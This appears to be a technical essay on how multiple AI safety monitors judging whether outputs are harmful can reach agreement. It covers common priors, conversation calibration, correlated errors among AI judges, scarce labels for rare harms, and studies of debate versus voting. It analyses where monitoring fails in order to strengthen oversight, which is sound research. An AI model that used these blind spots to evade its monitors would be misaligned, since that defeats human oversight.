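Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers whether agents can rationally keep priors that have causes like these. The paper introduces "pre-priors", an agent's beliefs about how it and others came to have their priors. Its main condition is that an agent's prior should match its pre-prior once updated on which priors everyone received. Under this condition, an agent can keep a prior that differs from another agent's only if it believes that the process that produced its own prior tracked the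 truth in a way that the other's did not.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can't attribute their disagreement to genes inherited in the usual way, because those genes have nothing to do with the size of the universe. Similarly, if two monitors differ only because of random initial weights, swapping those weights would not change how likely the output is to be harmful. A monitor that accepts this has no grounds for preferring its own 1% to the other's 20%. It might have such grounds if one of them had trained on real incident reports and the other on invented ones. The argument shows that the priors should be equal but doesn't determine their shared value.

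Aaronson isn't persuaded that rational agents must share a prior. He argues that Sunday school at least partly "initializes" a child's prior, rather than updating a universal prior over religions, and that nothing in physics or biology predicts that people would share one. Mathematics doesn't obviously supply one either. A popular proposal gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can produce, but the length of the program depends on the programming language. He also thinks that working out what we would believe under someone else's prior is very different from adopting it. But he doesn't conclude that every prior is rational, since "rational" would then have no meaning.

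It may not matter much to a developer who is right. Even if rational agents ought to share a prior, two trained models may not. If they don't, the developer can give both monitors the same base rate in their prompts or recalibrate their reports, without needing a philosophical argument for doing so.

### The cost of reaching a common prior

Monitors with different priors can reach a common one by exchanging messages, and can then follow Aaronson's protocol. For N agents, reaching a common prior takes on the order of N²D messages, where D is the number of possible states. This step accounts for the part of Nayebi's limit that grows with D.

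The argument relies on counting the cells in the agents' information partitions. According to the proof, each cycle of messages through the network must split at least one cell while the agents disagree. A cycle takes a number of messages proportional to N. After about N × D splits, the partitions are so fine that there is always some common prior that could have produced the agents' current probabilities.

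The monitors with priors of 1% and 20% reveal a gap in this proof. They disagree but have the same evidence, so no message can split a cell. Nayebi's procedure checks for a common prior after each set of messages and continues if it doesn't find one, so here it would never stop. The limit can hold only if the messages keep revealing new evidence. The partitions must also become very fine. For two monitors, the condition in the proof requires their combined evidence to identify the state exactly, including whether the output is harmful, and by then the priors would hardly matter.

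Nayebi also proves a lower limit on communication of order N² log(1/ε) bits for one question. But the example used in the proof has agents that already share a prior, so it doesn't show how much extra communication different priors require.

### Testing for a common prior

Hanson (2002) proves in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that if two agents share a prior, neither can tell the other whether the other's future estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one. This result could serve as a test for a shared prior. Aaronson cites the same paper for the rule that a listener's new estimate equals, on average, the number just announced.

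Hanson proves the result about direction with Aumann's averaging argument. Let X be monitor 1's estimate and Z its forecast of monitor 2's next estimate. Over the smallest commonly known event, M, both X and Z average to the probability of harm within M, so the average of Z − X is zero. If it is common knowledge that Z is never below X, no term in this average is negative, so every term must be zero.

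Unlike Aumann's theorem, this result applies at any point in a conversation, and it still holds if the agents receive new private evidence between messages. Monitors that read a growing log could therefore be tested while they work. With logged reports, the test has three steps:

1. Have the monitors take turns, and record each announcement a together with the listener's next report b.
2. Sort the cases by what both monitors knew when the speaker announced a, such as the earlier messages in the exchange.
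3. Calculate the average of b − a in each group. With a common prior, it should be close to zero.

For example, in all the cases where monitor 2 reported 20% and monitor 1 replied with 30%, monitor 2's next reports should average 30%. If monitor 2 always moves halfway, they will be 25%, and monitor 1 could have predicted that they would be below its own report. If the differences between monitor 2's next reports and monitor 1's replies in a group have a standard deviation of 15 points, 900 cases are enough to measure the average difference to within about half a point, so even a 2-point bias would be detectable.

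Whether the reasoning monitor looks biased depends on how the developer groups the cases. The reasoning monitor and the log monitor first reported 20% and 30%, without seeing each other's figures, and the log monitor then reported 60%. If the developer groups cases by both first figures, the reasoning monitor's 20% looks far too low. But that monitor didn't have the 30% figure when it announced 20%, so the fair comparison is with all the cases in which it announces 20%. The log monitor replies with 60% in a fifth of those cases and 10% in the rest, which averages to 20%.

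The theorem is about what the agents expect, whereas a log records what happened. If the monitors share a prior that doesn't match the real cases, the average of b − a may differ from zero even though they update perfectly. A developer can avoid this problem by asking monitor 1 to forecast monitor 2's next report and showing the forecast to both. If the forecast differs from monitor 1's own estimate, at least one of the assumptions is false, whatever the true frequencies are. The test doesn't identify which one, because a monitor that updates badly, or expects the other to, would also fail. Hanson says this result would be easier to test than earlier ones, but "far from easy".

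The test needs many conversations because, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed, almost any finite list of announcements from a single conversation is consistent with a common prior. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) gives a criterion that uses only the record of one conversation, but that conversation must be infinite. Suppose two agents announce their probabilities at the same time in every round, and the probabilities don't get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the agents share a prior, then with probability 1 the gaps between their announcements add up to a finite total. Gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The criterion can therefore rule out a shared prior even when two agents' estimates converge, if they converge too slowly.

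### A prior that is shared and wrong

Monitors that share a prior can all be wrong. They would still reach agreement as the theorem predicts, and could pass the forecasting test, because agreement and the test both depend only on how the monitors compare with each other. To find the error, a developer has to compare their reports with the correct answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch made this kind of comparison with AI judges, using 5,003 questions that people had already answered. The questions came from seven public benchmarks and covered essays, dialogue, chemistry answers and health advice. Three of the judges were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another was Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning, so we might expect it to make different mistakes.

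Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors about which Jev, a decision model, was most confident in the seven question sets that used graded scales. Three language models gave 252 verdicts on these questions, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other questions with the same criterion and correct grade. For Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, the language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

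We can use these figures to estimate how much a second opinion is worth. If the language models repeated every one of Jev's correct confident answers and 96.0% of its wrong ones, their agreement would multiply the odds that Jev was right by only about 1.04 (1/0.96). If they repeated the wrong answers only as often as independent judges would, their agreement would roughly double those odds. A monitoring system that treated the two judges as independent would therefore be far too confident whenever they agreed.

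When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the language models with stronger, more expensive ones from the same companies, the new models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Taking the median verdict of several judges did not significantly beat the most accurate single judge in any condition. Systems that passed Jev's less confident answers to one of the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

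Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two earlier measurements. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

These correlations don't prove that the models share a prior in the Bayesian sense. On the questions with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. The human raters also had each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges read rewritten criteria that may have left out some of the raters' conventions. The judges might all have taken the wording too literally, or learned similar habits in training. For example, a close relative of GPT-5.6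 Luna labeled part of the Decider's training data. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't separate these explanations. The one exception to the pattern was a set of learner essays, on which the language models were wrong about all of the Decider's most confident errors but repeated its exact answers no more often than expected by chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend designing decision models and language models so that each gets right what the other gets wrong. For monitors, this could mean training them on different data or building them differently. But the more the monitors differ, the less reason there is to think that they share a prior, or that each knows how the other would respond to the evidence. Steps that make shared errors less likely may therefore also make the monitors less likely to agree in the way the theorem describes.

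## Can calibration stand in for perfect Bayesian reasoning?

Two monitors can come to agree without a shared prior or information about how the other interprets its evidence, as long as both keep their estimates in line with what happened in past cases. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth prove this in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* and get the same limit on messages that Aaronson found for perfect Bayesians. Their method needs little computing power, but it requires feedback after each case on whether the output was harmful.

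### The cost of imitating a Bayesian

An exact Bayesian needs a probability for every possible state, which is impractical when the evidence is long. Aaronson therefore asks whether agents with limited computing power could imitate Bayesians by sampling. His agents can work out the answer in any given state, and can draw random states that fit their own evidence or any evidence the other agent might have. The imitation succeeds only if a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and has read every message, can barely tell the agents from perfect Bayesians.

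The monitors can meet this standard, but only with an enormous amount of computation. To interpret monitor 2's message, monitor 1 draws many states that fit its own evidence and estimates what monitor 2 would have announced in each. Each estimate requires another set of samples, and the samples branch again for every further message. With K samples at each branching and R messages, the total is about Kᴿ samples. K must also be very large, because most of the sampled states don't fit the messages and can't be used.

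If ε = δ = 1/2, the monitors only have to be within 50 percentage points of each other half the time. Even then, Aaronson's bound is more than 2^36,864 sampling steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. He conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) term in the exponent could be reduced to 1/(δε²), but the reduced term would still be 1,000 for ε = δ = 0.1.

### Conversation calibration

A monitor is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. Suppose the reasoning monitor and the log monitor assess 1,000 outputs that match their prior exactly. Their first reports and the outcomes would be:

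| Reasoning monitor's report | Log monitor's report | Cases | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 16% | 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 16% | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The log monitor is calibrated. Of the 400 cases where it reports 30%, 120 are harmful. But if we split these cases by the reasoning monitor's report, 30% is far too low for one group and too high for the other.

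Conversation calibration rules this out. For every pair of values v and v′, it requires that

Σ 1[pₖ = v] · 1[pₖ₋₁ = v′] · (pₖ − y) = 0.

The sum covers all cases in which the conversation reached message k. The speaker's report is pₖ, the other party's report just before it is pₖ₋₁, and y is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if not. Each 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so together they select one row of the table. In the first row, the log monitor's reports add up to 30 and 60 outputs were harmful, so the sum is −30. In the second row, the sum is +30. To bring both sums to zero after hearing the reasoning monitor, the log monitor must report 60% in the first row and 20% in the second, as a perfect Bayesian would.

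The log monitor can find these figures without knowing what an estimate of 20% implies about the agent's reasoning. It only needs a record of how often outputs were harmful when it found a contact and received that estimate. It doesn't need a common prior either. The two monitors with priors of 1% and 20% gave the same outputs probabilities of 9% and 71%. At least one of them is miscalibrated, and a record of outcomes would show which one, or that both are.

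The calibration condition is weaker than Bayesian updating because it depends on only the latest report, not the whole conversation. A Bayesian with a correct prior always meets it in the long run, no matter how the other party behaves.

### Why calibrated monitors agree

If two monitors are conversation-calibrated over a long enough series of cases, then in all but a fraction δ of the cases their estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages. The proof compares the squared error of each message with that of the next.

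1. Take all the cases in which one monitor reported v′ and the other replied with v. By conversation calibration, a fraction v of these outputs are harmful.
2. Over these cases, the average squared error of v′ is higher than that of v by exactly (v − v′)². In the first row of the table, for example, a report of 20% has an average squared error of 0.40 and a reply of 60% has 0.24. The difference is 0.16, or 0.4².
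3. If the monitors still differ by more than ε in more than a fraction δ of all cases, the message has lowered the average squared error by more than δε².
4. The average squared error can't exceed 1 or fall below 0, so there are fewer than 1/(δε²) such messages.

For calibrated estimates, the mean square that rises in Aaronson's proof and the error that falls in this one add up to the base rate, so the calculation is the same. The smaller limit for rare harms, p(1 − p)/(δε²), therefore also applies here if the first report is calibrated.

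With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is again 1,000 messages, but δ is now a share of the cases that actually occurred rather than a probability under a common prior. This holds even if an adversary chose the cases.

The conversation also makes the monitors more accurate on average. While more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going, each message lowers the average squared error by about δε², so longer conversations bring larger improvements over both monitors' opening reports. The monitors may not improve if they agree at once. For example, the monitors that read the payload and the decoder both report 50%, which is perfectly conversation-calibrated, and learn nothing from each other.

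### Making a monitor conversation-calibrated

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives a procedure, called Converse, that can make any model conversation-calibrated.

1. The model opens with its own estimate.
2. When the other party replies, Converse places the reply in a band, such as 20% to 30%.
3. Each combination of message number and band has its own forecaster, which keeps a record of past cases with that combination. The model announces this forecaster's estimate.
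4. The exchange continues until the two reports are within ε. When the outcome becomes known, every forecaster that took part adds it to its record.

Each forecaster looks for two neighbouring values, such as 29% and 30%, where its record suggests that the lower has been too low and the higher too high, and announces one of them. Whatever the outcomes, after T cases we could make a forecaster's reports perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 cases, that is an average of at most about 2 percentage points per report.

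Converse uses a model's own evidence only in its opening report, because its forecasters see only the other party's replies and past outcomes. Suppose both monitors use Converse, and the reasoning monitor opens with 20% and the log monitor with 30%. The reasoning monitor then checks the past cases in which the log monitor reported 30%, finds that 120 of 400 outputs were harmful, and announces 30%. The monitors now agree on 30%, but their combined evidence supports 60%.

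Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* by training a small function to predict the outcome from the speaker's own new estimate and the other party's last report. Given 30% from the log monitor and 20% from the reasoning monitor, such a function would learn to return 60%.

### Recommended actions and larger groups

Monitors could exchange recommendations, such as "block" or "allow", instead of probabilities. They agree within ε if, by each monitor's own estimate, following the other's recommendation would lower the expected payoff by at most ε. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A monitor that puts the probability of harm at 55% would recommend blocking the output, and one that puts it at 45% would recommend allowing it. By each monitor's estimate, following the other's recommendation lowers the expected payoff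 from 0.55 to 0.45, so they agree within 0.1.

The calibration condition now sorts cases by the two latest recommendations, so with three possible actions there are only nine groups for each message. The monitors still need internal estimates that are right on average in each group, but they never have to send those estimates. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shows that the monitors agree in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most about 1/(εδ) messages.

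With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 100 messages when monitors exchange recommended actions, instead of 1,000 when they exchange probabilities. The limit for actions is lower because when monitors disagree about an action by more than ε, the new recommendation is worth more than ε extra on average, whereas closing a gap of ε between two probabilities lowers the squared error by only ε². The two limits aren't directly comparable, though, because ε measures the value of a decision in one and a difference in probability in the other. The limit for actions also doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, while the limit for exchanging full probability estimates grows in proportion to it.

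For n monitors that exchange probabilities, the limit is 2n/(ε²δ) messages. One monitor acts as a hub and must be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, which need to be conversation-calibrated only with the hub. The hub can therefore sort cases by one other monitor's report at a time. If ten monitors each report in ten bands, this gives the hub 90 groups to track, compared with a billion if it sorted by all nine other reports at once.

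### What a recommendation leaves out

Agreement on an action can come quickly because the messages carry very little. Shi and colleagues show this with a task they call chained parity, which resembles the signs in Aaronson's slow conversation. In a version with three random signs, monitor 1 knows the first and third, and monitor 2 knows the second. The probability of harm starts at 50% and changes three times:

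- by 20 points, up if the first sign is + and down if it is −;
- by 15 points, in the direction of the product of the first two signs;
- by 10 points, in the direction of the product of all three.

Suppose the signs are +, − and +. Monitor 1 can't evaluate either product, so it announces 70%. Monitor 2 infers that the first sign is +, works out that the first product is −, and announces 55%. Monitor 1 can then infer the second sign and evaluate the last product, which is also −. It announces 45%, the pooled posterior.

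Suppose the monitors can only report "block" when their estimate is above 50% and "allow" when it is below. Monitor 1 reports "block". Monitor 2's estimate is 55%, so it also reports "block". If its sign had been +, its estimate would have been 85% and it would still have reported "block", so monitor 1 gets no new information and its estimate stays at 70%. Both keep recommending "block", although the output is more likely to be harmless. In this version, monitors that exchange actions settle on the wrong action in a quarter of cases.

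Longer chains have the same problem. Shi and colleagues prove that actions never reveal more than the first sign if the first change is larger than the second. Probabilities reveal one more sign with each message, as long as different signs always lead to different probabilities. Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a chain of 30 signs. When the networks exchanged probabilities, their error followed the theoretical curve over five messages. When they exchanged actions, they stopped improving, as predicted.

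Probabilities keep their advantage only if the listener can interpret them. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker that is over- or underconfident and also leans towards the last report it heard. Suppose monitor 2 moves only 80% as far from 50% as it should, then adds 90% of the distance between monitor 1's report and 50%. If monitor 1 reports 70%, monitor 2 announces 72% when it should announce 55%, and 96% when it should announce 85%. Monitor 1 expects either 55% or 85%, so it would take 72% to mean 85% and infer the wrong sign.

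Recalibration can undo this completely. Given enough past cases, a function that takes both reports as input would learn that a report of 72% following one of 70% means 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that this works for any degree of over- or underconfidence and any amount of leaning, as long as the speaker's report still rises with its true estimate. Recalibration can't recover information missing from the report, for example if the speaker rounds 55% and 85% to the same figure.

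### Four language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues also tested language models on a maze task that Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with one correct route from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two agents each see a different half of the cells. Before each move, they exchange four messages, then take the last speaker's preferred move. The attempt ends if they make a wrong move.

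The agents were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, all older OpenAI models. Shi and colleagues ran each model ten times on the same 30 mazes and compared several kinds of message:

| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred move only | The comparison for the other messages |
| Probabilities that the model states | Similar or worse for three models, slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini |
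| Stated probabilities after recalibration | At least double the success of raw stated probabilities after four messages, for all four models |
| Frequencies of each move in ten separate answers | Better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, about the same for GPT-5.4-nano |
| The whole response, including any visible reasoning | Almost no success for either of the two models tested |

Asking a language model for probabilities was therefore not enough to get the benefit the theory describes. Shi and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities with a small neural network trained on 100 other mazes. Calibration errors fell significantly for every model, which supports their explanation that poor calibration had been holding the agents back.

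The doubling in success rate may reflect only a small improvement in each move. The shortest route between the corners takes ten moves, and the agents have to get all of them right. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy of each move from 80% to 86% would double the success rate, from about 11% to 22%. The accuracy of a monitor that makes one assessment per output would rise by only the six percentage points.

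Much of the gain may also have little to do with communication. The correct move is down or right 97% of the time because of where the mazes start and finish. Shi and colleagues tried a simple rule that ignores the evidence. Whenever a model's preferred move was up or left, they replaced its report with 50% for down and 50% for right. This did about as well as the trained recalibration for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5, the recalibration was slightly better after several messages, so it had learned more than which moves are common. They report this comparison only for these two models.

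Recalibration could improve a monitor's estimates just by teaching it that harm is rare. If a monitor reports 20% too often, lowering all its estimates towards a base rate of 1% would reduce its average error without helping it recognise harmful outputs. A developer should therefore compare any gain from recalibration with the gain from a rule that uses only the base rate.

A model's consistency across ten separate answers isn't a reliable measure of its uncertainty. GPT-5.4-nano was fairly well calibrated when all ten answers agreed, but highly overconfident when they didn't. Recalibration did at least as well as sampling ten answers in both models tested, and needed only one answer per message.

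The agents in the maze weren't simply sharing evidence, so the failure of full responses doesn't necessarily contradict Chu and Shen's results, in which sharing the evidence worked better than combining probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini passed on its whole response, and GPT-5.4-nano wrote a free-form message to the other agent, under a prompt that ended by telling it to hurry. Neither was told to send its half of the map, which would have taken only 36 characters. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map by itself, far more than any pair of agents solved by exchanging probabilities. This experiment gives no reason to have two monitors exchange probabilities if each can send its evidence in a form that the other can use.

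### Records of rare harms

Correct answers were also easier to get in the mazes than they are in monitoring, because a program can find the correct move every time. To recalibrate monitors, a developer needs reliable records of which past outputs were harmful, but serious harms are rare and often hard to confirm.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees its limit on messages only with on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) labelled cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is a billion, and including the proof's constants makes it about 14 trillion. These figures allow for the worst possible sequence of cases, and recalibration helped in the mazes with far fewer labelled cases. But the 100 training mazes contained at least 1,000 labelled moves, and down and right were each correct in almost half of them. By contrast, if 1% of outputs are harmful, 1,000 labelled outputs would include only about ten harmful ones.

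Sorting the cases by two monitors' reports makes the shortage worse. Suppose a developer has labelled 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and sorts each monitor's reports into ten bands. The two sets of bands form 100 combinations, with an average of one harmful output in each. Each message in the conversation also needs its own record. If a combination contains 20 outputs and 3 of them are harmful, the estimated rate is 15%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. A smooth function like the one Shi and colleagues trained can use data from neighbouring combinations, but only by assuming that their rates of harm are similar.

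The most useful labels may also be the hardest to get. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a different scheme, in which a human lists possible answers, such as diagnoses, and an AI model removes unlikely ones and adds others the human missed. The model uses past cases in which the human's list left out the correct answer to learn when to add one. It needs at least nine of these cases to recover 90% of missed answers, and with fewer it has to add every possible answer. For two monitors, the equivalent cases are harmful outputs that one of them missed, and a developer may never learn that those outputs were harmful.

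If the developer records undetected harms as harmless, recalibration will make the monitors worse. Suppose two monitors both report a 1% chance of harm for each of 10,000 outputs, and 100 of the outputs are harmful, so the reports are correct. If the developer discovers only 20 of the harms, the recorded rate will be 0.2%, and recalibration will lower both monitors' estimates to that rate. The theorem will still hold, since its proof works for any set of labels. The monitors will agree, and their measured error will fall because they now predict discovered harms more accurately.

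Blocking outputs causes a related problem, because the developer may never find out what a blocked program would have done. Someone could read the code or run it in isolation, but that takes time, and their verdict may be wrong. If the developer leaves blocked outputs out of the record, the monitors get no feedback on the cases they considered most dangerous.

A developer can get reliable labels by planting outputs it knows are harmful or harmless. Harm will probably be much more common among these than in real use, so the developer must adjust the monitors' estimates. Suppose half of the planted outputs are harmful, and the monitors learn to report 90% when they see a certain kind of evidence. If only 1% of real outputs are harmful, the same evidence supports a probability of about 8%. This adjustment is correct only if planted and real harms produce the same evidence at the same rates,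 and the developer can't check that without some confirmed cases of real harm.

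## What do language models do when they see each other's answers?

Two monitors' estimates may move closer together because the monitors are learning from each other or because each is just splitting the difference, so convergence alone is not evidence of Bayesian updating. In most experiments with groups of language models, a single vote on the first answers is about as accurate as the group's answer after discussion, and sometimes much more accurate.

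### Averaging

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes DeGroot's repeated averaging as "a simple heuristic update rule", as opposed to one designed for inference. Suppose the reasoning monitor starts at 20%, the log monitor starts at 30%, and both keep 80% of the weight on their own view:

| Round | Reasoning monitor | Log monitor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
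| Start | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 1 | 22% | 28% | 6 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 26.8% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 23.9% | 26.1% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 24.4% | 25.6% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 25.4% | 0.8 |

Each round multiplies the gap between the monitors' estimates by 0.6, so after five rounds the estimates are within one percentage point of each other. This convergence adds no information about the output, since the log monitor's estimates would have changed in the same way if the reasoning monitor's 20% had been arbitrary. Their combined evidence supports 60%, which they can never reach by averaging.

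Averaging can make the monitors less accurate. Over all the cases in their prior, the average of their first reports has a mean squared distance of 0.0137 from the pooled posterior, compared with 0.0120 for the log monitor's first report alone. A developer would therefore do better to use the log monitor's first report and skip the exchange.

The final figure also depends on how much weight each monitor keeps on its own estimate. If the reasoning monitor keeps 80% and the log monitor keeps only 60%, the reasoning monitor has twice the influence and they settle at 23.3%. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, every update also gives some weight to the agent's first estimate. If that weight is 20% in the table above, the gap stops shrinking at about 3.8 points.

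Averaging works well when agents measure the same quantity with independent errors. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses this case. The equal-weighted average of ten such estimates has a tenth of the variance of one. If one agent has half the influence and the other nine share the rest, the variance falls only to 28% of a single estimate's, about what three or four equally weighted agents would achieve. Several runs of one monitor on the same text may fit this description, but two monitors with different evidence don't. By the earlier log-odds formula, their reports of 20% and 30% can justify a combined estimate of 91%.

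Some language models seem to average their answers with the ones they see. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the opinions of DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's averaging model almost perfectly, those of Qwen2.5 agents were consistent with it, and those of Mistral Large agents fit it worst. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) argues that averaging models cannot reproduce any deliberation in which an opinion moves outside the range of the starting opinions. Such a move is therefore better evidence of inference than convergence is, though erratic updating could also produce it.

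### Agents that count answers

Much of the research on language models that revise their answers concerns multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the group takes a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as keeping a count for every possible answer. In each round, the agent picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's count. It then adds one to an answer's count for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

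Suppose the correct answer is "harmful", and each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for "harmful" and 2 for "harmless". Each is right with probability 3/5, or 60%. If X of the five answer "harmful" in the first round, every agent's new probability of being right is

(3 + X)/(5 + 5).

If all five answers are right, an agent's belief in the correct answer rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. On average three are right, which leaves it at 60%. The agents' expected belief in the correct answer never changes, however many rounds they debate. Choi and colleagues prove this for any agent whose belief equals the average belief of the agents it observes. This condition always holds for identical agents that all see one another.

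Voting still helps. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this model, that falls slightly to 66.7% if they vote after a round of debate, because the agents' new beliefs all depend on the same five answers and so they tend to be wrong at the same time.

The estimates of Bayesian agents with private evidence also form a martingale, but only when we average over harmful and harmless outputs together. Choi and colleagues instead hold the correct answer fixed, and a Bayesian's expected belief in that answer then rises as evidence comes in. Before the log monitor has any evidence, it gives every output an 18% chance of being harmful. Its average estimate for harmful outputs rises to 23.3% when it reads the log and to 30% when it receives the reasoning monitor's estimate. For harmless outputs, the average falls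 to 16.8% and then 15.4%.

The monitor's average estimate over harmful outputs always equals the mean square of its estimates divided by the base rate, so it rises with the same quantity that Aaronson's proof depends on. Shi and colleagues' chained task shows the same pattern. With three signs, ideal agents' expected belief in the correct answer rises from 50% to 58%, then 62.5%, then 64.5% as they exchange three probabilities.

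The agents in the counting model use Bayes' rule to estimate how often their peers give each answer, rather than which answer is correct. Each agent then starts giving answers at the rate it has estimated. Its peers have no private evidence, since everyone has read the same question and their answers differ only by chance. A Bayesian who saw five peers' answers, and knew only that each peer was independently right 60% of the time, could do no better than side with the majority, which would be right 68.3% of the time. Debate can do better than a majority vote only if the agents share something beyond their answers, such as an argument that a listener can check.

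### Five agents and seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five copies of Llama3.1-8B. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. In the main version, every agent saw all the answers from the previous round. These are the average accuracies:

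| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, voting on the first answers gave the highest average accuracy, and longer debates did worse. Sparser communication gave similar results. Having a central agent combine the answers did worse still, at 65.5% for Qwen2.5 after two rounds.

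Much of the difference for Qwen2.5 comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76% after two rounds. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate averaged 73.4% after two rounds, but debate was about two points behind after five. With Llama3.1, debate's disadvantage was more general, and it was about 2.5 points behind voting after two rounds even without arithmetic.

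The counting model doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the counting model predicts. But after three rounds, Qwen2.5 scored 67% on arithmetic, well below the 81% that a single agent scored alone. In groups the size of the one in my example, the loss of independence would lower the score by only a point or two, so the agents were probably also persuading one another to abandon correct answers.

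Choi and colleagues then made any agent that gave the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen2.5's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This rule needs an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice, and part of the gain comes from giving wrong agents several more tries. Two practical versions favoured the previous round's majority answer instead. They scored 75.2% and 75.8% after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

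### Tests on stronger models

Both of these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024. Choi and colleagues repeated two benchmarks with the larger Qwen2.5-32B and found almost no difference between voting and debate. Voting scored 94.3% on one and 86.7% on the other, and two rounds of debate scored 94.0% and 86.3%.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compared a vote among seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents. They tested two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three mathematics benchmarks. Across the six comparisons, debate scored higher than voting once, the same once and lower four times. Its one higher score was with GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest problems, 86.4% against 84.7% for voting. Its largest deficit was with Gemini, 74.8% against 86.4% for voting.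 Debate had fewer agents but used more than twice as many tokens in every comparison.

Other results are more favourable to debate. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, as the counting model predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B had a gain that lasted across rounds. The gains tended to be larger when the first vote more often missed a right answer that some agent had proposed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting on average across several open-weight models, but many wins and losses cancelled out.

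*HCP-MAD* (2026) uses a staged debate among different models. It scored 54.04% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote, a difference of three questions on the 198-question version of that benchmark.

None of these comparisons includes a frontier model of late 2026. The difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 suggests that we shouldn't assume newer models will behave like the older ones.

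### Four ways to improve on a vote

Three papers from 2026 start from the counting model and change one or more of its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) starts the debate with more varied answers and trains agents to attach confidence scores to them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) trains a model to criticise conflicting solutions. Yoa and colleagues hold a discussion only when the first agent is unsure. The gains below are averages over each paper's benchmarks, except in the last row, which covers only the three mathematics benchmarks.

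| Change | Assumption it replaces | Gain over a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| More varied first answers (Zhu and colleagues) | The debate starts from a random sample of answers | 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 for Llama3.1-8B |
| Trained confidence scores (Zhu and colleagues) | Every answer has equal weight | 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.2 for Llama3.1-8B |
| Trained critique (Liu and colleagues) | Agents learn only from how many peers gave each answer | 4.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B |
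| Adaptive debate (Yoa and colleagues) | All agents revise in the same way on every question | About 1 point, with about a fifth of the tokens |

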